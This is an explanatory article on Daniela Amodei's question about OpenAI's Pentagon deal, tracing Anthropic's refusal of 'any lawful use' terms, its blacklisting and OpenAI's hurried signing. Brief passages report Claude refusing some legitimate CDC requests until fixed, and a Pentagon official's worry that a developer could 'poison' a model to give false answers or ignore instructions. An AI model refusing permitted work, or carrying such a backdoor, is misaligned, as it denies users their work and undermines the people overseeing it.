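# Daniela Amodei's criticism of OpenAI's Pentagon deal

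## What did Daniela Amodei say about OpenAI, and what was she referring to?

Daniela Amodei is the president and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In October 2026, on Walter Isaacson's podcast *The Builders*, she asked whether OpenAI's deal with the US military was principled or opportunistic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one of Anthropic's main rivals. It signed the deal in late February 2026, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic for insisting that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

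That is a paraphrase of her question. Searches found no transcript of the episode or news report of the remark, so her exact words, Isaacson's question to her and any qualification she added remain unconfirmed.

The media company Kaleidoscope launched the show on 14 October 2026, with iHeartPodcasts as distributor and a new episode due each week. The launch announcement, Podnews' *Walter Isaacson’s New Podcast, The Builders, Launches With Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* (2026), lists "Dario and Daniela Amodei" together among the guests. Dario is Daniela's brother and Anthropic's chief executive. The pairing suggests a joint interview, but it doesn't show whether he took part in the exchange about OpenAI. The announcement gives no date for their episode.

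Asking whether a deal was opportunistic commits the speaker only to the answer being in doubt, whereas an assertion that it was could be wrong and would need evidence. Still, few people publicly ask whether a competitor acted on principle without expecting some listeners to conclude that it didn't. It is impossible to judge how far Amodei meant that without the rest of the conversation, in which she may have gone on to answer the question herself.

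The two words are not opposites, either. A company can hold sincere views about military AI and still choose to act just when its rival has lost the customer. One way to separate the motives is to ask whether OpenAI would have accepted the same terms, at the same speed, if Anthropic had kept its place. If so, the timing was incidental. If the sudden opening led OpenAI to accept terms it would otherwise have turned down, "opportunistic" fits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, contacted OpenAI after those talks soured, according to Fortune (2026). This is partly in OpenAI's favour because it suggests the company was not chasing its rival's work, although a company can also be opportunistic about an opening that someone else offers it.

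Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the same word before October, when he conceded that the hurried agreement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also defended the deal in a question-and-answer session on X the weekend after the signing, while admitting that the "optics don't look good". Both concessions are about how the deal looked, and a rushed signing can look bad whatever the motive. Neither admits anything about OpenAI's motive, which is the subject of Amodei's question.

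The same searches found no reply from OpenAI. Altman discussed Anthropic in a Politico interview that month, describing a remaining gap between the two companies on regulation. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the interview on 5 October, nine days before the podcast launched, so he can't have been answering Daniela Amodei.

Daniela's question about OpenAI was pointed but hedged, and milder than her brother's language. In a memo, Dario attacked OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and wrote that Anthropic had "held our red lines with integrity", The Decoder reported. Unlike a question, these are assertions he can be held to. He had also been more visible than Daniela in the dispute. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) covers his emails with Michael, which a court later released. Dario also went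 on CBS News after President Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic.

Her other appearances in 2026 are only roughly comparable. In May she and Dario spoke with Oprah Winfrey. In the transcript on Cockatoo, one of them, probably Dario judging by the exchange, says "we've done a better job" and then softens it by adding "this is a hard situation for everyone." In June Bloomberg's Emily Chang interviewed both of them for *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026). Later that month Daniela spoke alone at Stanford, where the audience question about government concerned regulation and innovation, according to The Transcript Desk's episode guide, *Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*. None of these is a statement by her about OpenAI's contract, and they give little basis for reading the October remark as a hardening of her views.

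### The founders' break with OpenAI

Amodei came to AI from outside computer science. She told the investment firm Sixth Street (2026) that she was a literature major and that she was struck by the mix of disciplines among Anthropic's early staff, who included political scientists, ethicists and biologists. She and Dario had both worked at OpenAI, where he helped create GPT-2, an early language model. In 2021 they and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

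Dario's explanation for leaving OpenAI has become more critical over time. Fortune (2023), introducing an interview about his concerns with OpenAI, attributed his departure to a wish to build a more trusted model. In a 2026 interview, he cited distrust and dishonesty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the founders as "safety-minded refugees" from OpenAI, which is close to how they describe themselves. These accounts all reflect the views of people who left OpenAI to compete with it and so have reasons to remember it unfavorably.

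Amodei's inside knowledge of OpenAI is a reason to take her podcast remark seriously, though that knowledge is more than five years old. But she also helps run a company that exists because its founders didn't trust OpenAI to do the job, and a finding that OpenAI behaved opportunistically would suit that story very well.

The contrast with OpenAI also helps Anthropic commercially, because buyers who care about trust are a large part of its market. Roose and Newton (2026) recall in *Machine Gods* that Anthropic in its early days had fewer than 200 workers in a cramped office, who treated business as an afterthought. Anthropic now sells Claude mainly to businesses, with a particular strength in writing software. OpenAI is best known to the public for ChatGPT, but the two companies' markets overlap heavily. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, a profile of the Amodei siblings from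 when investors valued the company at $183 billion, describes Claude as the AI that many companies prefer over OpenAI's. By June 2026 the valuation in Bloomberg's title was $965 billion, and by 20 November Anthropic had sold shares to the public in a record-breaking offering.

### The dispute behind the question

Four terms carry most of the argument.

A *usage policy* is a company's own set of rules on what customers may do with its AI models. *Any lawful use*, sometimes worded "all lawful purposes", is the contract standard demanded by the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). It lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law permits. A usage policy conflicts with this standard when it is stricter than the law. For example, a policy could forbid a way of analysing data about Americans that no statute forbids. Under a contract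 for any lawful use, the Pentagon could do that analysis anyway, and the company would have no contractual ground for objecting.

The Pentagon objected to a private supplier adding its own prohibitions to the limits that statutes, courts and the Constitution already place on the military. Critics sometimes overstate this as a demand for AI with no limits at all, and the title of WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) gives a similar impression. The Pentagon's objection has some force, because officials answer to elected leaders and Anthropic's managers don't. The released emails, in Constantin's account, show that the two sides were fighting over guardrails, not over whether the military could use Claude.

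*The two restrictions* are the conditions Anthropic would not give up, which Scientific American lists as no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. Mass domestic surveillance means collecting or analysing data on large numbers of people inside the United States without individual suspicion. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human making the decision. In a 28 February interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Dario Amodei argued that AI models have a basic unpredictability nobody has solved, and that no one had yet worked out who would oversee an army of drones with no soldiers deciding whom to shoot.

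Anthropic's restrictions are not a refusal to take part in war, and they still allow much military work. Fortune reported in March that the armed forces kept using Anthropic's technology during the US war on Iran, when AI was helping them identify potential targets quickly. Software that proposes targets is not a fully autonomous weapon under the definition above if people then make the decision.

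The last term, *supply-chain risk designation*, is the official label that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put on Anthropic. It bars military contractors from using the company's products in their work for the Pentagon, so its effect goes well beyond the loss of one contract. Michael defended the underlying worry on a podcast in March, saying that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military, gave false answers on purpose or ignored instructions. That danger could be real without justifying the label.

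In late 2024, Anthropic became the first major AI company to agree to work on classified US military networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The relationship included a $200 million contract, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow all legal uses of Claude, and Anthropic rejected what officials called their "best and final" offer shortly before a deadline on Friday 27 February, as Nolan (2026) reported. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI signed its deal within hours. On Monday 2 March, after complaints from its own employees and the public, it strengthened the language of its contract. Anthropic went to court, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government's actions were "unlawful retaliation",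 according to a CNN report quoted by CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. The litigation was still under way on 14 October, the day the series *The Builders* launched, when Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company wanted the full federal appeals court in Washington to revisit a 2–1 ruling on the designation.

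One disputed point bears directly on her question. The Pentagon told Dario Amodei's interviewer in February that it had agreed in principle to both restrictions and wanted a deal. Fortune described OpenAI's eventual agreement as similar to the one Anthropic had held. If both accounts are right, the two companies may have disagreed less about what the military should do with AI than about which contract wording would hold it to those limits, and OpenAI could have signed without giving up either one. Anthropic says the wording was the whole problem.

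## Why did Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic refused because a contract for any lawful use would have ended its two restrictions, and it didn't believe existing law ruled out the uses it was worried about. It was willing to keep supplying the military. By February 2026 it had agreed to drop most of its other limits, and Dario Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree. The Pentagon answered that the elected government decides what the military may do, and that a company selling it software shouldn't be able to add its own rules.

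### From a signed contract to an ultimatum

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon awarded the company its contract in July 2025 with those limits in force. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for giving the department's three million staff direct access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

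Emil Michael took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025 and reviewed its existing contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's contained "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. Planning strikes is ordinary work for a military, so if Michael described the contract correctly, he had good reason to renegotiate it. But by February 2026, Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions in the talks and kept what it called "two critical exceptions", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

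Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand official policy on 9 January 2026. In a memo on AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Much of the memo is about speed, and Hegseth wanted the newest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making a model reliably do what people intend. Anthropic would argue nearly the opposite about weapons. The memo also left Michael little room to grant a permanent exception, even if he favored one.

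The talks had stalled by then, partly because Dario fell ill in December, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026), which appeared after the two men's emails became public in a court filing on 30 June. Michael wrote on 14 January to get them moving. The next day Dario sent him a detailed explanation of the proposed guardrails. He said they came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not a comment on the Pentagon's skill in running operations. On 15 February he was still clearing up misunderstandings, and suggested that some of Anthropic's intent might have got "lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

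Michael was blunter in public, saying in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026) that a company can't sell AI to the Department of War and then not let it "do Department of War things". He later described the talks to Pirate Wires as "three months of knockdown, drag-out negotiations". But Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that they "remained cordial and amicable" through 27 February. Michael also filed declarations in the case and didn't dispute her account.

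In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also insisting that OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". An official claimed that one of the three had agreed and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. So the demand doesn't look like a pretext for getting rid of one disliked supplier.

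On Tuesday 24 February, Dario and Heck met Hegseth. By Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it.

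Hegseth's own memo had allowed 180 days, until early July, for new contract language. Will Rinehart's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (2026), an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that the formal designation came after 53 days. Rinehart finds serious failures in the department's process, although he thinks its underlying concerns were legitimate.

### The offer Anthropic turned down

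On Thursday 26 February, Dario said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. In the same statement he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. According to Nolan's *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was still negotiating in good faith, but that the contract language it had received overnight made "virtually no progress". The spokesperson said the Pentagon had framed the new wording as a compromise but added "legalese" that would let it disregard the safeguards "at will".

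Dario described that legalese in his CBS interview, hours after Hegseth announced the blacklisting. He said the Pentagon sent language that seemed to meet Anthropic's terms but contained loopholes (transcript, The Singju Post, 2026). One applied "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", and another allowed the Pentagon "to do anything in line with laws".

His view that such phrases conceded nothing is understandable. If a contract forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance unless the Pentagon deemed it appropriate, the Pentagon would decide when its own promise applied, and Anthropic could never show that the Pentagon had broken it. If the exception instead covered anything in line with the law, the contract would forbid only surveillance that was already illegal, so the terms would again allow any lawful use.

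These fragments are Dario's recollection in an interview, and he had a strong motive to present the offer as hollow, but they fit the Pentagon's public statements. On the day of Dario's refusal, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, repeated that it wanted Claude "for all lawful purposes" and wouldn't let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Fortune (2026). Yet the Pentagon told CBS that it had agreed in principle to both restrictions. Those positions are consistent only if the restrictions prohibited nothing that was otherwise lawful.

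The Pentagon may have been acting in good faith when it offered to write the law into the contract. Officials who believe the law should be the only limit on the military could offer no more than that, and they may have felt they were being generous.

The dispute over surveillance centered on one phrase. Parameter, citing the Financial Times, reported that talks collapsed when Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to delete language about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Dario told his staff in an internal memo that this phrase addressed his main worry about misuse. Coinlive, summarizing the same memo, places the request at the end of the negotiations. Both reports rely on Dario's account. If it is right, the two sides had moved on from debating what "mass surveillance" means to disagreeing about one specific activity, which Anthropic wanted to forbid and the Pentagon wanted to keep as an option.

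Michael gives a different account of how the talks ended. In the podcast interview that CDR Salamander transcribed in August, he says Hegseth gave Anthropic "a week to work it out" and that on the Thursday it announced it was pulling out, calling Trump a dictator and comparing Musk to Stalin and Altman to Hitler. "There was no component of policy," he adds. In the court's undisputed chronology, Anthropic had three days. The statement Dario issued that Thursday was about policy, and Anthropic said it was still negotiating. Dario did attack both the Pentagon and OpenAI in a memo to staff that Friday, so Michael may be mixing the memo up with an earlier conversation, or he may be exaggerating for a friendly audience.

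Michael's own emails also make it hard to believe that Anthropic had walked away. On 4 March, after the blacklisting and after OpenAI had signed, he wrote to Dario that he had gone over the latest draft with his lawyers and "I think we are very close here". Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reports that many people at Anthropic or advising Dario believed they had been "within inches of a deal", though Hegseth still insisted on all lawful uses. The two sides could have agreed on nearly everything else and still been stuck on that point. But Michael, at least, thought that wording could close the gap, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that Anthropic wasn't talking about policy at all.

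### Autonomous weapons

Anthropic's first objection to fully autonomous weapons was that the models aren't good enough. Dario Amodei told CBS that a weapon run by today's AI might hit the wrong person, kill a civilian or fire on its own side, because it would lack a human soldier's judgment. A company that trains and tests a model is in a strong position to know about such flaws, and he relied on that point in the emails.

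Dario had a second objection that better models wouldn't remove. Armies rely on a chain of people who can each use common sense, and that chain would be gone if one person or a small group coordinated ten million drones. He wanted a discussion about "who is holding the button and who can say no". He didn't rule out such a force, since an adversary might build one first, and he said Anthropic was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon develop prototypes in a sandbox, a closed test environment, but by his account the Pentagon wasn't interested unless it could do as it liked from the beginning. Rinehart, who has more sympathy for the Pentagon's aims, also faults it for turning down joint research and testing that would have built its own expertise.

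Heather Roff, who was the main writer of the Pentagon's 2020 principles on AI ethics, gave some support to the technical worry. She told WBUR that there are limits to how far language models can go in high-stakes operations. The first principle says military personnel remain responsible for what AI does when they use it, and another requires that they be able to switch a system off.

Michael's reply was about speed. His favorite examples are good ones, and they involve defense. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while the soldiers are asleep, too many for people to fight off. In another, a barrage of hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, leaves 90 seconds to respond. Golden Dome, the missile shield the administration wants to build partly in orbit, would have to distinguish warheads from decoys and choose a weapon in about that time, and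 stationing human gunners in space is impractical. In cases like these, requiring a human decision could get the people on the ground killed.

Anthropic says its terms never prevented any of this. Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* quotes the company as saying that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have allowed missile defense and similar uses, and Dario repeated the point to the Pentagon on 24 February. Michael partly agrees. In March he said that Anthropic had granted an exception for the drone swarm and was amenable on Golden Dome, but that having to think of the exceptions in advance exasperated him. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he said. That complaint holds up even if every draft allowed missile defense, because the next emergency might involve something else.

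The two sides contradict each other about what Anthropic proposed for unforeseen cases. Michael says that when he raised the hypersonic missiles, Anthropic's people told him to call them whenever he needed an exception. He made the same claim in a court declaration, where he dated the exchange to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He says 20 people in the room can confirm it. Anthropic called his description "patently false", as Pirate Wires acknowledged.

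Michael said in March that the military had 90 seconds and no human could do the job, but by August he was saying it had two minutes and "a guy with a joystick who could do this". A weapon that a person decides when to fire with a joystick isn't fully autonomous, so Anthropic's restriction wouldn't have applied to it. Small changes like these are normal when people retell a story, and they don't show that he made up the phone call. Somebody at Anthropic quite possibly suggested a call as an improvised answer to a hypothetical, while the lawyers were drafting terms that made a call unnecessary.

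Michael justified the blacklisting partly by writing that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", a claim he bases in his declaration on the December exchange. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

### Surveillance of Americans

Anthropic conceded that much of the surveillance it feared is legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. "It was just never useful before the era of AI," Dario told CBS. Location data on millions of phones is of little use to an agency that needs human analysts to go through it, but an AI model could work out where every owner lives, works and worships, and match that with what they read online. In its public statement, which The Washington Times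 (2026) quotes, Anthropic warned that AI can assemble such records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life — automatically and at massive scale".

A promise to obey the law would not prevent this kind of surveillance. Anthropic argued that it is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. The computer scientist David Bader made a similar point in Nazzaro's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026): "Frontier AI fundamentally changes the surveillance calculus."

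Dario also made a more technical argument. Anthropic believed that Claude, if used for mass surveillance, might collect far more information about Americans than its user intended and so accidentally break civil liberties law. Anthropic's engineers are well placed to make this claim because it concerns how the model behaves. They have no special authority on whether Congress has fallen behind on data purchases, which is a political judgment.

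Michael regards both of Anthropic's issues as "red herrings". He told Pirate Wires that spying on Americans isn't the Pentagon's business: "we're not the FBI, we're not the Department of Homeland Security". He suspected Anthropic of leaking the two most frightening topics from a long negotiation to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who dislike Trump. He also thought it absurd for an AI company to complain about bulk data. "You guys buy databases, you guys scrape the internet at mass scale," he said. He has a point about consistency, but a government's power to arrest people is a good reason to hold it to a stricter standard than an AI company.

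According to the same interview, the Pentagon already uses commercially obtained data, partly to fine-tune its AI systems and partly to build better intelligence profiles. This complicates his dismissal, because it means the phrase "analysis of bulk acquired data" concerned a real practice. It also suggests an innocent motive for wanting the phrase out of the contract, since a broad reading could have banned work the Pentagon was already doing. Such terms are hard to draft. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that the words "illegal surveillance of Americans" only seem simple, and that there are whole armies of lawyers behind them.

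Nolan reported that the Pentagon also said publicly it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or taking humans out of targeting decisions. That may well have been true, but an intention doesn't bind the next undersecretary, and Anthropic was asking for a binding commitment.

### Who should set the limits

Someone could agree with everything Anthropic said about weapons and data and still think a company shouldn't be the one to act on it. "The law is the law," Michael says in CDR Salamander's transcript. Congress passes it, the president signs it, and a supplier that wants restrictions beyond it is trying to create its "own law". When the military buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the manufacturer doesn't tell the military where to fly it. Voters can replace the people who run the Pentagon, but not Dario Amodei.

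CDR Salamander adds an argument from its author's service with the NATO-led force in Kabul, where he had to plan around the conditions that contributing countries put on the use of their troops. In his example, a district might have 2,500 soldiers, of whom commanders could send only 100 into combat. Two restrictions from one supplier are a much smaller burden, but the burden might be comparable if a dozen suppliers each set their own restrictions.

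Michael grew more worried that a supplier could veto military operations after the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior Anthropic executive asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military uses Claude, how Claude had been used in the raid. According to Michael, the executive implied that Anthropic might pull the software, or add a guardrail to block an operation, if it didn't like the answer. Anthropic denies this and says it has only had routine technical discussions with its partners. Nobody disputes that Dario told the Pentagon, before the blacklisting, that he didn't object to Claude's use in the raid. The raid can't have started the quarrel, since the Pentagon had demanded months earlier that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of Claude.

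Anthropic also could not have switched Claude off in the middle of a battle. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and can't see what users type. The two restrictions were only written promises. Even so, a written promise can make a careful officer hesitate, and a supplier that disapproves of a war could decline to provide its next model to a department that wants every upgrade within 30 days. Safeguards can also misfire. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix this.

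When CBS asked why Americans should trust a company over their government, Dario said that Anthropic can choose what to sell and the Pentagon can choose another supplier. This answer doesn't require that trust, and it is the most defensible part of his case. Judge Lin noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a vendor that would allow all lawful uses. Rinehart thinks the state can reasonably insist on deciding what lawful military use is, and objects only to the state punishing a company that turns the deal down.

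Dario was less convincing when he defended relying on Anthropic's judgment until Congress acts. He agreed that Congress should set the rules and that arguments between a company and the Pentagon were "not tenable in the long term", but argued that Congress is slow and Anthropic sees the technology first. The interviewer asked how Congress would ever catch up if AI keeps moving this fast. "I think there's only catching up once," he replied, without giving much reason to expect it. On Boeing, he said that generals understand aircraft, which have been around for a long time, far better than they understand AI. That is a fair reason for generals to listen to the company that makes the AI, but it doesn't by itself justify letting the company make the final decision.

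He also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, nobody in the military had yet run into either restriction. An interviewee in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* concluded that the Pentagon objected less to the substance of these two restrictions than to "the idea of usage restrictions in general". Hegseth's memo supports that conclusion, since it covers every supplier and every restriction on lawful use.

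The power Anthropic gained by refusing depended on whether the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. Hegseth had told Dario that the Pentagon had many other vendors, but Michael admits that it was "single-threaded on this one vendor at the time" and that he needed time to bring in others. Nolan reported that xAI had agreed to some classified work by 27 February, though the journalist Steven Levy told WBUR that people in the military thought its model less reliable than Claude. Until the Pentagon had a replacement it trusted, Anthropic's freedom to refuse was uncomfortably close to the veto that Hegseth said no company would have.

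## Why did OpenAI sign when it did?

OpenAI signed on the night of 27 February because the Pentagon's break with Anthropic had made slow talks about classified work urgent. Altman says he hurried because of the dispute, since a quick agreement might calm the Pentagon and give Anthropic a way back. His critics think he saw a rival losing an important customer and took its place. Both accounts fit much of what happened, but some of OpenAI's choices that week are hard to explain as peacemaking.

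### How the deal came together

OpenAI was already a military supplier. In 2025 it agreed to build prototypes for the armed forces under a contract worth up to $200 million over two years, and Google, xAI and Anthropic also agreed to build prototypes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The records The Intercept sued for include a document, signed by both OpenAI and the Pentagon on 6 February 2026, that accepts an expanded version of OpenAI's contract. The released text has a clause about how rarely the models should refuse requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that this clause was in the final version, but they don't deny the expansion. So OpenAI was expanding its military work almost three weeks before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum.

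OpenAI had stayed out of classified work, though. Altman said it had turned down earlier classified deals "that Anthropic took", and that Pentagon officials were "genuinely surprised" it would now consider one, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after signing, explains that the company hadn't thought its safeguards were ready and had been working hard on them. But Altman also said OpenAI had long planned to do "non-classified work only", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. A company with that plan would have had little reason to prepare safeguards for classified networks, unless the plan changed well before February. These accounts all come from OpenAI.

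Nobody has given a firm date for the start of the classified talks. Altman said they "shifted into high gear" in the week of Anthropic's deadline, and sources told Axios that they had accelerated during the dispute (*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). Both accounts imply that the talks had already begun at a slower pace.

The fullest account of the last few days is *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, for which the New York Times reporters Frenkel, Metz and Barnes interviewed a dozen people from several companies and government agencies. They report that Altman and Michael spoke by phone on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and had a rough framework within a day. Michael says he contacted OpenAI. Metz (2026), in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, writes that Altman "started his own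 talks", which sounds more like OpenAI's initiative, though the two versions could describe the same call. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reports what Altman told his staff on Friday afternoon.

| Date and Eastern time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | OpenAI and the Pentagon expand their 2025 contract | Signed document obtained by The Intercept |
| 25 February | Altman and Michael discuss a classified deal by phone and have a framework within a day | Unnamed people who spoke to Frenkel and colleagues |
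| 26 February, evening | Altman tells staff he shares Anthropic's red lines and is exploring a deal | Memo obtained by Axios |
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic | Public post |
| 27 February, soon afterwards | Altman tells staff an agreement is emerging | One person present and a written summary seen by Goldman |
| 27 February, 5:14 p.m. | Hegseth announces the supply-chain risk designation | Public post |
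| 27 February, about 10 p.m. | Altman and Michael finish the details by phone, and Altman then announces the deal | Unnamed people for the call, a public post for the announcement |

Altman's Thursday memo, written before he had a signed deal to defend, supports the reported start of the talks. He wrote that OpenAI had held "some meetings to discuss this over the past couple of days". The contract records also date the signing to 27 February.

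OpenAI signed within hours of the blacklisting and about two and a half days after the first reported call, which is very fast for a contract on classified military AI. On Thursday night Altman was promising more meetings with OpenAI's safety teams "before we decide what to do", so those teams had about a day. The terms of the safeguards weren't settled when he signed. Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the following Wednesday that they "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. OpenAI and the Pentagon had allowed three months to settle them.

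### What Altman said before the deadline

In the Thursday memo, Altman called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry". He wrote that OpenAI had long believed AI shouldn't be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and that humans should stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026) reported his support on national radio on the day of the deadline. Altman also told CNBC that, despite his differences with Anthropic, "I mostly trust them as a company" (quoted in *OpenAI's Sam Altman Takes Jab At Anthropic, Says 'It’s Bad For Society'*, The Free Press Journal, 2026).

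Much of the anger at OpenAI that weekend came from people who had heard all this as a promise to stand with Anthropic, which was more than Altman had promised in his memo. He said he was looking for a contract that would cover any use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of the exceptions. In other words, he expected the law to rule out the surveillance, and limiting use to the cloud to rule out the weapons, because a weapon in the field would need a model running on the weapon itself. The deal he signed a day later works in roughly this way, so he didn't reverse himself overnight.

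But this was never Anthropic's position, because much of the surveillance it feared was lawful. Altman could truthfully say he shared Anthropic's red lines while disagreeing about what would enforce them, and most people who saw the headlines would have missed the difference. The memo may also have understated how far the talks had gone. Altman wrote that OpenAI was going to "see if there is a deal", but if the chronology from Frenkel and colleagues is right, he and Michael already had the outline of one.

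### The case for hurrying

In his question session on X on 28 February, Altman wrote, "The reason for rushing is an attempt to de-escalate the situation." He thought the conflict was becoming dangerous for Anthropic, for competition and for the country. At a Morgan Stanley conference a few days later, he said it had become increasingly clear that things might "go very badly". Kahn explains that the fear was that the government might nationalize an AI company or force one to hand over its technology. The fear had some basis, because Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act on 24 February.

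The Pentagon and Anthropic were stuck on whether a supplier could impose limits beyond the law. OpenAI had a sensible plan for resolving this. If OpenAI, which said it had the same red lines, found terms the Pentagon would accept, Anthropic could adopt them too and neither side would have to back down in public. Altman said OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if the deal calmed things and would keep looking "rushed and uncareful" if it didn't.

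But the same deal took away the Pentagon's best reason to be patient with Anthropic. Frenkel and colleagues write that Michael had the OpenAI framework as "an ace up his sleeve" during his last call with Anthropic's executives, when the two sides were close to agreement. When the deadline passed, the Pentagon gave Anthropic no more time. Altman may not have wanted this, but he must have known that an available replacement would weaken Anthropic's position.

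By the time Altman signed, Hegseth had already announced the designation. Signing couldn't prevent it but might have helped to reverse it that weekend, because the Pentagon didn't send Anthropic formal notice until 4 March. This is the best argument for signing quickly, but Altman himself partly undercut it. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," he told employees in an internal post on Monday 2 March, which he then shared publicly and which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes. In the same post he insisted that OpenAI had been "genuinely trying to de-escalate things" and said the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Techdirt, a technology blog that was scathing about the deal, criticised the word "looked" as evasive. His admission about Friday matters more, because if the announcement could have waited, calming the dispute didn't depend on making it that night.

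Altman's other public reason was that the Pentagon "clearly needed an AI partner". Military need is a good explanation for why OpenAI would want a classified contract in 2026, but not for why it signed on that particular Friday. The United States and Israel attacked Iran within hours of the signing, so the Pentagon's need was urgent, but OpenAI couldn't help yet. The military went on using Claude, and a week into the war Metz reported that OpenAI's systems were still not in use on classified networks.

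Fear could also have played a part. Altman denied that the Pentagon had made any threat, explicit or implicit. But he agreed that a later dispute over what is legal could lead the government to give OpenAI the same designation, and said the deal "clearly exposes us to some risk". He had just watched this happen to a competitor. A company can give in to that kind of pressure without a direct threat, in which case neither "principled" nor "opportunistic" describes its motive very well.

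### Money and influence

OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, also answered questions that weekend. According to Slashdot, OpenAI said the deal was worth "a few million $", which was "completely inconsequential" compared with its revenue of more than $20 billion and not worth a public relations disaster. If the figure is right, the first payment can't have been much of a motive.

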